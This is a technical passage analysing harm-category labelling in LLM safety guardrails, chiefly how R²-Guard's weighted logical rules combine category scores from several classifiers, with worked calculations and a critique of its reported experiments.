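The override connects each harm category only to the verdict, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether knowing that a text is violent helps to detect harassment. The results do suggest that checking the category labels can help somewhat on obvious cases, but with more false alarms on ambiguous ones.

With this rule, GLiGuard's average F1 for prompts was 87.7. The best model compared, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 89.4 and has over 20 times as many parameters. One might expect a larger gap if scoring categories separately made verdicts much worse, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of separate scoring.

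GLiGuard did less well when tested by the developers of *Opir*, a competing guardrail. They reported an average F1 of 0.69 across 12 safety tests, compared with 0.80 for their own largest model and 0.81 for the best model, from Nvidia. Opir also scores each category with a separate sigmoid. Since the two guardrails assign categories in much the same way, the gap between their scores is probably due to their training.

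### What the labels record

GLiGuard can assign several harm categories to a text, but each unsafe text in its training data had only one. The data came from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues report that the training part of WildGuardMix had no harm categories, so they asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of 14 for each unsafe text. However, *Opir* describes WildGuardMix as covering 13 risk categories and includes a test on its subcategories, so the dataset does seem to have some category information.

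For ExpGuard, a guardrail for finance, medicine and law, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three language models each choose one category for a text, and kept the text only if at least two agreed. If one model chose violence, another harassment and the third hate speech, the researchers discarded the text, even though all three models had classified it as unsafe. The filter removed 4.8% of the specialised texts the researchers had generated.

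Practice varies across the datasets:

| Data | Categories | Labels per unsafe text | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2022) | 8 | several allowed | people |
| Llama Guard (2023) | 6 | one | Meta's red team |
| GLiGuard (2026) | 14 | one | GPT-4.1 |
| ExpGuard (2026) | 13 | one | three language models |

If each training text has only one label, a guardrail cannot learn from the labels that harassment and violence often occur together. The probability of harassment given violence is zero in such data, so the guardrail falsely learns that every pair of categories is mutually exclusive.

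Allowing annotators to choose only one label can distort the scores. Suppose a message threatens a neighbour because of her religion, and everyone agrees that it is hateful, violent and harassing. Annotators limited to one label pick hate 40% of the time, violence 35% and harassment 25%. A model that learns these choices perfectly will score similar messages 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With thresholds of 0.5, OpenAI's rule would wrongly label the message safe. Each score is the probability that an annotator picks that label, rather than the probability that the harm is present. Because the choices are mutually exclusive, the verdict should be based on the sum of the scores, which is 1 in this case.

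GLiGuard has two protections against this. It has a separate safety label, and when no harm category reaches 0.5, it outputs the highest-scoring one, which for this message would be hate. Llama Guard would also be protected, since it outputs "unsafe" before it selects a category. A guardrail that derives its verdict from category scores alone would not be protected.

ExpGuard's filter causes a subtler loss because it discards texts on which the three models chose different categories. Choi and colleagues thereby removed some of the doubtful examples, where modelling the categories jointly would have been most likely to help. Their reason was sensible, since a guardrail learns badly from disputed labels.

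Even when annotators can assign several labels to a text, they may not record every relation between categories. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 3.43% of texts had at least one harmful label. If every text in a severe subcategory also had the label for its broad category, the five broad labels would cover all of these texts, and their shares would add up to at least 3.43%. They add up to 2.78%, possibly because some texts had the narrow label without the broad one. But the total is only 3.30% even with the three subcategories included, so the published figures must contain an error or leave something out, and we can't use them to confirm that annotators applied the broad label whenever they applied the narrow one.

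Two public datasets are more useful for studying how categories interact. Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones, and allows several labels per text. BeaverTails, the training data for the guardrail BeaverDam, contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs that people labelled for 14 kinds of harm. However, the number of categories does not show how often two of them occur together or how well annotators agreed on each.

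Aegis 2.0 also has a problem with context. Zaratiana and colleagues found that it labels fragments such as "Yes, that is the one" as unsafe, apparently because the annotators had seen the whole conversation. A guardrail that receives only the fragment doesn't have the information that explains the label. If annotators had marked the fragment as both violence and harassment, the two labels would appear dependent given the text, even though the guardrail would be missing only the rest of the conversation.

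Developers often reuse these datasets. Opir's training data includes parts of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and ExpGuard's includes part of Aegis 2.0. A relation that the original annotators left out can therefore be missing from several guardrails, even if their designs are unrelated.

### Taxonomies supplied at run time

The relations among categories become harder to learn when the categories change from one user to the next. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* presents Roblox Guard 1.0, a model from the gaming company Roblox. Like Llama Guard, it reads the taxonomy along with the text, but Roblox trained it on 384,233 examples from several sources with different taxonomies. The sources included Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, which supplied almost 100,000 of the examples.

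Roblox kept each source's own labels and treated every category as a distinct task. This preserves what the original annotators meant, since "hate" may be defined slightly differently in each dataset. However, the labels don't record how a category in one taxonomy relates to a category in another, so the model would have to infer this from the definitions.

Roblox tested the model on 2,872 prompts with responses, using its own taxonomy of 25 categories, including unusual ones such as directing users to other platforms. Two of three policy experts had to agree on each label. The full model achieved an F1 of 79.6%. A version trained only on the public datasets achieved 20.3%, even though it also received the taxonomy.

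Roblox generated the full model's additional training examples from a policy document containing all its categories, so the model's 79.6% is not evidence that it can handle unseen categories. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without that training, scored 66.3%, which suggests that a capable model can apply a new taxonomy fairly well by reading it. The published category counts add up to exactly 2,872, so this test also has only one label per text and cannot show whether a model recognises two categories at once.

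*Opir* trains on a taxonomy of 996 categories, with 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones below them and 854 at the lowest level. Its encoder reads the candidate labels together with the text, and a sigmoid scores each label separately. Language models wrote 30 unsafe prompts for every category, and a panel of three other models checked that the prompts were unsafe.

With 996 categories there are 495,510 possible pairs, compared with 78 for OpenAI's thirteen. There are about 30,000 initial prompts, and even the full English training set, with 426,356 examples, is smaller than the number of pairs. Most pairs cannot have enough examples to estimate how often the two categories occur together.

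Opir may still represent many of the categories as related. Its encoder was trained on large amounts of ordinary text before any safety training, so it probably represents "harassment" and "intimidation" as similar in meaning. The same is true of guardrails built on language models. This earlier training could supply relations missing from the safety labels, though safety training on examples with only one label might then weaken them.

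Opir's scoring step does not enforce the category hierarchy, so it is easy to check whether the model captures at least the logical relations between categories. One could run it on a few thousand texts and count how often a narrow category scores higher than its parent.

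## R²-Guard: how written rules link the categories

R²-Guard runs several existing guardrails on the same text and combines their category scores into a single probability that the text is unsafe. The combining step uses 52 written rules about how the categories relate to one another and to the verdict. Because R²-Guard doesn't change the guardrails themselves, anything it adds must come from this step.

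The 35 category scores come from four guardrails: 11 from OpenAI's model, 6 from Llama Guard, 6 from Perspective (Google's comment filter), and 12 from Nvidia's Aegis. The calculation also needs a starting score for "unsafe" as a whole, called p_t below. Kang and Li list a fifth guardrail, ToxicChat-T5, among R²-Guard's components. It supplies none of the 35 category scores, so it may be the source of p_t.

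### Weighing every combination of labels

In each of the 35 direct rules, one category implies "unsafe". Each of the 17 indirect rules links two categories, for example "self-harm/intent implies self-harm". All 52 rules are soft. Each has a weight, and breaking it makes a set of labels less likely but not impossible.

To apply the rules, Kang and Li use a Markov logic network, a standard way of combining probabilities with rules that have exceptions. It goes through every possible combination of yes and no for the 35 categories and "unsafe", and gives each combination a number:

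F(μ | x) = Π_i [p_i μ_i + (1 − p_i)(1 − μ_i)] × exp(Σ_j w_j · 1[μ obeys R_j])  (1)

- x is the text, and μ is one combination of labels. μ_i is 1 if label i applies in that combination and 0 if it doesn't. There are n = 36 labels, and the last one is "unsafe".
- p_i is the score for label i. The square bracket equals p_i if the label applies and 1 − p_i if it doesn't.
- R_j is one of the 52 rules and w_j is its weight. The term 1[μ obeys R_j] is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it.

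The product on the left is the probability the combination would have if all the labels were independent. The exponential on the right then multiplies it by e^w for every rule that the combination obeys. To get the final score, R²-Guard adds up the numbers for all combinations that include "unsafe" and divides by the total:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_{μ with μ_n = 1} F(μ | x) / Σ_{all μ} F(μ | x)  (2)

Here is the whole calculation for one category and one rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. The self-harm score is 0.6 and p_t is 0.4. These scores are invented, as are those in later examples unless otherwise noted, and the results come from applying the equations to them.

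| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of scores | Obeys the rule? | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | yes | 1.77 |
| no | yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes | 1.18 |
| yes | no | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | no | 0.36 |
| yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | yes | 1.77 |

Only the third combination breaks the rule, because the rule allows a text without self-harm to be either safe or unsafe. The two unsafe rows add up to 2.96 out of 5.09, so the score rises from 0.40 to 0.58.

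### Direct rules can only raise the score

With direct rules alone, the sum over billions of combinations reduces to one line. In every combination that includes "unsafe", all the direct rules hold. Those combinations therefore add up to p_t times e^W, where W is the sum of all the weights. In the other combinations, the rule for category i holds only if category i is absent. Each category then contributes (1 − p_i)e^(w_i) + p_i, and dividing everything by e^W gives:

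P(unsafe) = p_t / (p_t + (1 − p_t) Π_i [1 − p_i(1 − e^(−w_i))])

If the weights are positive, each term in square brackets is at most 1, so the result can't be lower than p_t. If all the weights are zero, the result is p_t. With very large weights, the product approaches Π(1 − p_i), which, if the categories are independent, is the probability that none of them applies.

R²-Guard is meant to correct the practice of treating safety categories independently, but its direct rules pool the scores as though each category were a separate piece of evidence. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, behaves as if the categories overlapped completely.

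Low scores in many categories can combine into a high final score. Suppose a harmless text gets 0.05 in all 35 categories and p_t is 0.20. The average weight that Kang and Li learned from simulated scores is 5.57, which makes a combination about 260 times less likely for each rule it breaks. With that weight for every direct rule, each bracket is 0.950, their product is 0.167, and the final score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.167) = 0.60. R²-Guard would therefore flag the text at a threshold of 0.5, even though no guardrail gave it a score above 0.20.

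Developers of later rule-based guardrails have had a similar problem, which Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a "granularity artifact" in *PL-Guard*. A more detailed policy has more rules, and many weakly supported rules can add up to a high overall score. Their guardrail avoids this by acting only on the strongest rule.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies the same kind of network to the actions of AI agents. Chen, Kang and Li warn that a threshold on the absolute probability may cause many false positives, so they compare the probability when the action is included to the probability when it is left out, and allow the action only if the difference is large enough. R²-Guard does not make this comparison, an omission that matters less for AUPRC than for a product with a fixed threshold.

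### What the indirect rules change

Suppose a narrow category (the child) and the broad category that contains it (the parent) each have a direct rule, and p_t is 0.5. Suppose also that the rules have such large weights that combinations breaking them have almost zero probability.

If the child category scores 0.9 and the parent 0.1, the direct rules alone give an unsafe score of 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.92. Adding the inclusion rule "child implies parent" removes the combination "child yes, parent no", which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This leaves 0.19 for the unsafe outcome. The safe outcome still allows only "neither", with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the unsafe score falls to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.09) = 0.68.

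| Scores | Rule added | Direct rules only | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| child 0.9, parent 0.1 | child implies parent | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| child 0.9, parent 0.9 | child implies parent | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A 0.9, B 0.9 | A implies not B | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | A implies not B | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The inclusion rule therefore discounts a flag that the parent category doesn't support. If a model gives a text 0.9 for self-harm/instructions and almost 0 for self-harm, one score is wrong, and it may well be the self-harm/instructions score. With a parent score of zero, the child's flag would have no effect and the result would stay at 0.5. This is a sensible way to suppress false alarms, but it also weakens a correct flag when the parent's score is wrong.

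The last two rows show an exclusion rule, under which two categories cannot both apply. It lowers the score exactly when both categories are flagged. The second flag still raises the score above the 0.91 that a single flag of 0.9 gives, but by less than it would without the rule. For joint harm, where the combination is worse than its parts, the adjustment should raise the score.

As long as the weights are positive, neither kind of rule can lower the final score below the starting score, p_t. Indirect rules penalise the same category combinations whether the verdict is safe or unsafe, while direct rules penalise only the safe verdict. A harmless text with a starting score of 0.8 will therefore end at 0.8 or higher, whatever its category scores. The rules can still improve the ranking of texts by raising the scores of harmful ones more.

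### Do the rules move the score in the right direction?

The message "By tonight this will all be over" scored 0.3 for each of two mutually exclusive harms. If the categories were independent, the probability of harm would be 0.51. A rule stating that the two harms exclude each other should raise it to the correct value of 0.60.

In R²-Guard it has the opposite effect. If we consider only the two categories and not the verdict, the rule removes the combination "both", which had a probability of 0.09. "Neither" accounts for 0.49 of the remaining 0.91, or 54%, so the probability of at least one harm falls from 0.51 to 0.46.

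| How two categories scoring 0.3 relate | Correct | Independent | After a heavy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| They exclude each other | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The inclusion rule moves the probability most of the way to the correct value, while the exclusion rule moves it away. This happens because the network doesn't preserve the scores it receives. Ruling out "both" lowers the probability of self-harm from 0.30 to 0.21 / 0.91 = 0.23. An accurate score of 0.30 would already have taken the other reading into account, so the rule makes the guardrail count it twice.

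The calculation is defensible if each score comes from a detector that assesses one harm without any information about the other. The rule that the harms exclude each other then adds new information, and both scores should fall. How well this describes R²-Guard depends on how the component guardrails work. It seems unlikely to fit OpenAI's scores, which one model produces together from shared features.

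### The seventeen indirect rules

Kang and Li print the full list of rules, which makes it possible to check what knowledge R²-Guard actually contains.

| Guardrail | Categories | Inclusion rules | Exclusion rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama Guard | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Perspective | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Aegis | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 2 |

Eight of the 15 inclusion rules more or less follow from the category names. They are OpenAI's six (such as "hate/threatening implies hate"), Perspective's "severe toxicity implies toxicity", and the Aegis rule that sexual content involving minors is sexual content.

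The other seven rules are generalisations, and some are poor. In the rules for Perspective, profanity implies an insult, and in those for Aegis it implies harassment, but saying that last night's match was "bloody brilliant" does neither. Aegis's category for criminal planning and confessions implies both violence and a threat, though tax evasion usually involves neither. Suppose a request for help with tax fraud scores 0.9 for criminal planning and 0.1 each for violence and threats, with p_t at 0.5. The direct rules alone give a score of 0.93. Adding the two inclusion rules, again with very large weights, lowers it to 0.57, although the guardrail had identified the crime correctly.

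Llama Guard's only inclusion rule is that guns and illegal weapons imply violence and hate. Yet no text in Llama Guard's training data had both labels. If its scores reflect that training, a request to buy an illegal gun might get 0.9 for guns and 0.1 for violence. In this case, shown in the first row of the table of added rules, the rule would lower the score from 0.92 to 0.68 even though Llama Guard had labelled the text as it was trained to.

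Under one of the two exclusion rules, self-harm/intent excludes self-harm/instructions. This rule lowers the score of a message that contains both, even though such a message deserves urgent attention. Under the other rule, self-harm in Llama Guard's taxonomy excludes sexual content.

Kang and Li's running example contradicts that second rule. It describes a drunk woman who finds herself naked in bed with a man and now wants to hurt herself to numb the emotional pain. They give scores of 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm/intent, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for "unsafe". The Markov logic network raises the "unsafe" score to 0.63, which Kang and Li credit to the rules capturing "cross-category intercorrelations".

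The equations suggest instead that the direct rules provide the whole increase, while the rules that link categories reduce it. With a weight of 5.57 for every rule, the three direct rules alone would raise 0.48 to 0.81. Adding "self-harm/intent implies self-harm" lowers that to 0.75, because the narrow category scores higher than the broad one. If "self-harm implies not sexual content" applied to these scores too, the result would be 0.71. Kang and Li don't give the weights behind their 0.63, which were presumably smaller. In the rule list, the exclusion applies only to Llama Guard's categories, while the names in the example match OpenAI's. But R²-Guard runs Llama Guard on every text, so a text like this one would trigger the rule there if Llama Guard recognised both harms.

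No indirect rule links categories from different guardrails. OpenAI's self-harm, Llama Guard's self-harm and Aegis's "Suicide and Self Harm" categories largely overlap, and a rule linking them would have been easy to write. Without one, R²-Guard treats their scores as three separate pieces of evidence. If all three scores and p_t are 0.3 and everything else is zero, the result is 0.55, so R²-Guard labels the text unsafe even though each of the four scores indicates that it is probably safe. This is double counting if the same alarming word raised all four scores.

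The rules also cover only 17 of the 595 possible pairs among the 35 categories. In OpenAI's taxonomy, every rule links labels within one broad category, so R²-Guard has no rule connecting hate with violence or harassment. No rule makes two mild signals together count as worse than either alone. R²-Guard's rules thus mostly express logical relations, with little about label dependence and nothing about joint harm.

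### Splitting the network into clusters

Equation (2) sums over 2ⁿ combinations, and every added category doubles the number. For 36 labels that is about 69 billion. Kang and Li therefore offer a second version, which they describe as a probabilistic circuit, a tree-shaped model that breaks a large calculation into smaller ones:

1. The software draws a graph with one point per category and an arrow for every rule in which one category implies another.
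2. Spectral clustering, a method for cutting a graph where it has few connections, divides the categories into groups.
3. The software adds the "unsafe" label to the first group and applies equations (1) and (2) to that group alone. This gives an updated unsafe score.
4. The next group starts from the updated score in place of p_t, and so on until the last group.

This gives exactly the same answer as the full network if no rule connects two groups. In that case, each group multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by its own factor, so the order doesn't matter. In classifier chains, which also work through the labels in sequence, the order can change the result considerably.

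The 17 indirect rules divide the 35 categories into 19 groups, with no rules linking one group to another. The largest group contains four Aegis categories: sexual content, sexual content involving minors, profanity and harassment. Working through the groups one at a time would require 168 combinations in total. This smaller calculation can replace the full one because the rules are so sparse.

Kang and Li justify the clustering by saying that some categories, such as self-harm and sexual content, have little logical connection. But Llama Guard's exclusion rule connects those two categories. If they end up in different groups, the rule has no effect because neither group contains both labels. Dropping an exclusion rule raises the score, which could be why the clustered version gives the running example 0.65 instead of 0.63, but different weights would also explain the difference.

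Kang and Li report that the clustered version takes an average of 0.0062 seconds per text and the full network takes 0.1123. The difference hardly matters in practice, because running Llama Guard takes 1.34 seconds. The timings for the two versions first appeared in their July 2024 preprint, whose system took its categories from fewer guardrails. The conference paper reprints them along with the old average AUPRC, so they probably don't describe the final network with 35 categories.

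### Learning the weights

People write the rules, but each rule's weight is learned in training. Kang and Li offer one training method for developers with labelled texts and another for those without.

The first, called pseudo-learning, uses synthetic data. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the score for each category. It discards any draw that contradicts an inclusion rule, such as one with self-harm/instructions above 0.5 but self-harm below 0.5. The label y for each remaining draw is 1 (unsafe) if any score exceeds 0.5 and 0 (safe) otherwise. The software then adjusts the weights to minimise the same loss that GLiGuard uses for a single category, with the final score from equation (2) as the prediction.

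Pseudo-learning takes the label y from OpenAI's rule for the verdict, so it trains R²-Guard to imitate the simple method it is supposed to improve on. The simulated scores contain no information about which harms occur together in real texts. They reflect relations between categories only through the discarded draws, which add nothing to the written rules.

If the software draws all 35 scores at once, practically every simulated text would count as unsafe. The chance that no score exceeds 0.5 is one in 2³⁵, or about one in 34 billion, and it stays below one in 400 million even after the contradictory draws are discarded. Training would then do little except push the weights upwards. Kang and Li may have simulated smaller groups of categories, where safe draws are more common. They report weights averaging 5.57 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so the procedure gave all the rules fairly similar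 importance.

The second method, real learning, uses texts that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The component guardrails score each text, and the software minimises the same loss with the human label as y. If profanity often occurs in harmless chat in the labelled texts, the weight of "profanity implies unsafe" should fall. The label is still the only training signal, so a rule linking two categories gets a high weight if it helps to predict "unsafe", whether or not it describes how the categories relate. Real learning can reduce the weight of a bad rule, such as the one about tax evaders, to almost nothing, but it cannot add new rules.

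### Adding and removing categories

To add a category, a developer needs a model that scores it, a direct rule and any indirect rules that connect it with existing categories. The other guardrails need no retraining. Kang and Li demonstrate this by adding hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one after another. Building the model for a new category may be most of the work if the category is unusual.

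Each new category can also raise the score. In the earlier example with 35 scores of 0.05, adding a thirty-sixth would raise the result from 0.60 to 0.61. Each increase is small, but they add up, so a threshold chosen for a short taxonomy may be too low for a long one.

Deleting a category's rules may not stop R²-Guard from flagging that category. The developer of a writing tool for crime novelists could delete the rules for violence, but the starting score, p_t, comes from a guardrail that presumably still counts violence as unsafe. A murder scene with a p_t of 0.9 would still have a final score of at least 0.9, so the developer would also need a different starting score.

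Kang and Li consider categories that appear without warning a largely hypothetical problem, because laws and company policies usually define what is unsafe. For future work on such cases, they suggest comparing a new text with typical examples of each known category and of harmless text. A person would review the text if it is far from all of them.

### The limits Kang and Li admit

Kang and Li name two limitations. People have to write the rules by hand, and the method cannot handle rules beyond first-order logic, such as rules about the order of events.

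ShieldAgent addresses both for AI agents that browse the web and carry out tasks. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "never delete a file before the user has confirmed". The software then repeatedly splits vague rules and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the results. Some extracted rules may still be inaccurate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so they rely on learned weights to soften them. *GuardAD* (2026) extends Markov logic networks to self-driving cars, with weighted rules that cover several recent moments instead of one. Both systems evaluate actions over time, so neither supplies the missing links between categories of harmful text.

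Each of R²-Guard's 52 rules joins two yes-or-no labels. First-order logic can also express statements about every member of a group or about relations between people, but the rules use neither. Richer rules would fit Equation (1) without any change to it, so first-order logic is not really what limits R²-Guard.

A rule for joint harm, for example, could say that bleach and ammonia together imply "unsafe", with no rule linking either one alone to "unsafe". If p_t is 0.2 and the rule has a very large weight, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.57 when both ingredients score 0.9, and 0.22 when one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1. The network could therefore represent joint harm, but someone would have to anticipate the dangerous combination and supply a detector for each product, even though each is harmless on its own.

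PL-Guard uses rules of this form for prompts and answers. A language model estimates the probability of conditions such as "the request is harmful" and "the response refuses". Under one rule, an exchange is a violation only if it contains both a harmful request and a harmful instruction, so a harmful request that the chatbot refuses does not count. Chatterji and colleagues also varied how detailed the policy was. With 16 conditions instead of 4, harmful answers fell from 4 to 1 out of 200 unsafe prompts, and needless refusals fell from 41 to 36 out of 250 safe ones. Using 24 conditions brought no further improvement. The differences are only a few prompts, and another language model judged the answers, so this is weak evidence that writing more detailed rules is worth the effort.

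## What the experiments with written rules found

Kang and Li tested R²-Guard and eleven other guardrails on six datasets of safe and unsafe text. Five of the datasets are public: OpenAI's moderation test set, ToxicChat, XSTest, Overkill and BeaverTails. Kang and Li wrote the sixth, TwinSafety, in which every unsafe prompt has a safe twin with similar wording. They calculated each guardrail's AUPRC on every dataset and averaged the six values:

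| Guardrail | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|
| R²-Guard | 0.882 |
| Logic tensor network | 0.835 |
| Maximum-score ensemble | 0.833 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 0.831 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 0.829 |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.776 |
| Llama Guard | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o with three worked examples | 0.745 |
| OpenAI | 0.733 |
| Azure | 0.693 |
| Perspective | 0.641 |
| Detoxify | 0.587 |

The maximum-score ensemble runs the same component guardrails as R²-Guard and takes their highest score. Like R²-Guard, the logic tensor network combines scores with rules, but it uses simple arithmetic instead of weighing every combination of labels, multiplying scores for "and" and adding them for "or". Kang and Li attribute R²-Guard's lead over the network to exact reasoning, but they don't say whether the network received the same 52 rules. If it did, writing the relations down was not enough by itself, because the network beat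 the ensemble by only 0.002.

R²-Guard scored 0.910 on ToxicChat and Llama Guard scored 0.698, a 30.4% lead that the abstract highlights. However, one of R²-Guard's components, ToxicChat-T5, comes from the makers of that dataset and scores 0.885 on it by itself, so the gain over what was already available is 0.025.

All results are averages of three runs, and the paper gives no margins of error. The figures vary between versions of the paper. The abstract on the conference page for Kang and Li's paper gives a 12.6% lead over Llama Guard, which matches an older average of 0.869. The final average gives a lead of 14.2%.

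### Adding and removing rules

The experiment that bears most directly on interactions between categories compares R²-Guard with and without each kind of rule:

| Version | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Maximum-score ensemble, no rules | 0.833 |
| Direct rules only | 0.841 |
| Indirect rules only | 0.436 |
| Direct and indirect rules | 0.882 |

Kang and Li report that the direct rules improved the score by 0.8% and the indirect rules by a further 4.9%. The first figure is an absolute difference and the second is a relative increase. As absolute differences, the gains are 0.008 and 0.041, so the 17 indirect rules, which link categories, added about five times as much as the switch from the maximum to direct rules.

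The 0.436 for indirect rules alone looks like a disaster, but it says nothing about whether the relations are useful. Without direct rules, nothing connects the categories to "unsafe". Let G be the total over all combinations of category labels, including the effect of the indirect rules. G is the same whether the verdict is safe or unsafe, so it cancels:

P(unsafe) = p_t G / (p_t G + (1 − p_t) G) = p_t

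With only indirect rules, R²-Guard returns its starting score, p_t, whatever the category scores are. This version got an AUPRC of 0.429 on XSTest, where a random ranking would get about 0.44 because 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. It got 0.534 on TwinSafety, where half the prompts are unsafe and a random ranking would get about 0.5. The starting score in this experiment therefore seems to have contained almost no information about which prompts were unsafe.

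Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this. Setting all the rule weights to zero should also return p_t, yet on OpenAI's test set that version scored 0.854, while the version with only indirect rules scored 0.275. Either the two experiments used different starting scores or one of the results is wrong. ToxicChat-T5 alone can't have supplied the starting scores for the 0.854 result, because it scores only 0.787 on that dataset.

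The starting score could also affect the main comparison. If the version with both kinds of rules had an informative starting score and the version with only direct rules did not, part of the rise from 0.841 to 0.882 would come from that difference rather than from relations between categories. The paper doesn't give the starting score for each version.

### Where the gain comes from

The improvement is uneven across datasets. The second column gives the best score of any single R²-Guard component on its own, with Aegis-Permissive as the version of Aegis.

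| Dataset | Best component | Ensemble | Direct rules | Both kinds | Added by indirect rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.870 (OpenAI) | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.029 |
| ToxicChat | 0.885 (ToxicChat-T5) | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.031 |
| XSTest | 0.884 (Aegis) | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.916 | 0.024 |
| Overkill | 0.912 (Aegis) | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.012 |
| BeaverTails | 0.806 (Aegis) | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.033 |
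| TwinSafety | 0.773 (Aegis) | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.780 | 0.119 |
| Average | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.882 | 0.041 |

TwinSafety, a dataset that Kang and Li wrote themselves, accounts for about half of the total gain from the indirect rules. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.041 to 0.026. On TwinSafety, the complete system, with five guardrails and 52 rules, scores 0.007 higher than Aegis, one of those guardrails, which scores 0.773 alone.

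Three of the five components do only slightly better than chance on TwinSafety. Perspective scores 0.583, and OpenAI and ToxicChat-T5 both score 0.607, while a random ranking would score 0.5. The ensemble takes the highest score from any guardrail, so a weak guardrail can override Aegis. The indirect rules may have helped by reducing the effect of the weak guardrails' errors, since inclusion rules discount unsupported flags and 10 of the 17 indirect rules apply to OpenAI's or Perspective's categories. Running the ensemble with only Aegis and Llama Guard would show how much of the gain a developer could get by leaving out the weak guardrails.

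The rest of the table is more favourable to R²-Guard. Indirect rules raised the score on all six datasets, while direct rules alone lowered it on three. R²-Guard also beat its best component on every dataset, by 0.027 on average, and a developer would not know in advance which component that would be. Some part of the combination therefore helps, although the gain is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

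### A stronger baseline

Taking the maximum score is a weak way to combine guardrails. If one guardrail scores "I murdered that pizza" at 0.8 for violence and four others score it at 0.05, an ensemble that takes the maximum ranks it above a real threat that all five score at 0.7. Averaging would give the pizza sentence 0.2 and the threat 0.7. The ensemble did worse than its best member on OpenAI's test set, BeaverTails, and TwinSafety.

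Kang and Li conclude from R²-Guard's lead over the ensemble that modelling interactions among categories is important. But R²-Guard differs from the ensemble in two ways: it pools evidence from many scores, and it links categories. A better baseline would pool the scores without linking them. Logistic regression does this with one learned coefficient per category score:

log-odds of "unsafe" = b + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a₃₅s₃₅

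Here s₁ to s₃₅ are the 35 category scores, and b and the a's are numbers learned from texts labeled safe or unsafe. A guardrail that raises many false alarms would get small a's. Each score adds to the total regardless of the others, so the model can't use a relation between two categories.

R²-Guard with only direct rules has much the same structure as logistic regression, because its log-odds are a sum with one separate term per category. But training on simulated scores gives every rule a similar weight, however reliable the guardrail behind it is. Logistic regression would show what better weights can achieve without links between categories.

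A second regression could then add 17 terms, one for each pair of categories that an indirect rule connects. Each term would be a coefficient times the product of the pair's two scores, such as those for self-harm/intent and self-harm. If the first regression already scored about 0.88, R²-Guard's gain would probably be due to pooling. If the second regression clearly scored higher than the first, the relations would be contributing something. The paper reports neither regression. The fair comparison for both would be with the version of R²-Guard that learns its weights from labelled texts, since the regressions also need labels.

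Even an improvement from the 17 products would not prove that the rules describe real relations, because any rule that discounts a lone high score might help with noisy detectors. A test would be to replace the rules with arbitrary ones, such as "harassment implies sexual content", and compare the results. Kang and Li also added all 17 indirect rules at once, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the rules that follow from definitions from the effect of the doubtful ones, such as profanity implying an insult.

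Controlled comparisons of this kind are feasible. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports one for guardrails that write an explanation before their verdict. Removing only the explanation did not reduce accuracy.

### Do the rule weights reflect relations between categories?

Kang and Li offer more direct evidence that R²-Guard captures relations among categories. They trained the weights on labelled texts from BeaverTails, then compared the weights of rules involving five categories with how strongly those categories correlate. Higher weights tended to go with stronger correlations, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.801 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

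Five categories form only ten pairs. If each pair supplied one data point, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient would run from about 0.35 to 0.95. Even that interval assumes the pairs are independent, although they share categories. The result still suggests that the training picked up some label dependence from real data, but it doesn't show whether this made R²-Guard more accurate.

Another experiment suggests that the exact weights hardly matter. Kang and Li gave all the rules the same fixed weight and measured AUPRC on OpenAI's test set:

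| Weight of every rule | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.925 |
| 1,000 | 0.928 |
| Learned from simulated scores | 0.927 |

At a weight of 10, breaking one rule makes a combination of labels about 22,000 times less likely, so rules with weights of 10 or more are practically absolute. R²-Guard works slightly better with a weight of 10 than with learned weights, even though "profanity implies an insult" then counts exactly as much as "self-harm/intent implies self-harm".

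Kang and Li see this as a strength. They say the rule list contains only useful rules, so any reasonably large weight works. The data are consistent with that explanation, which would mean that the useful knowledge lies in which categories the rules connect, but they fit the noise-filter explanation equally well. The correlation of 0.801 doesn't favor either explanation, because if equal weights perform just as well, the differences among learned weights don't explain the system's accuracy.

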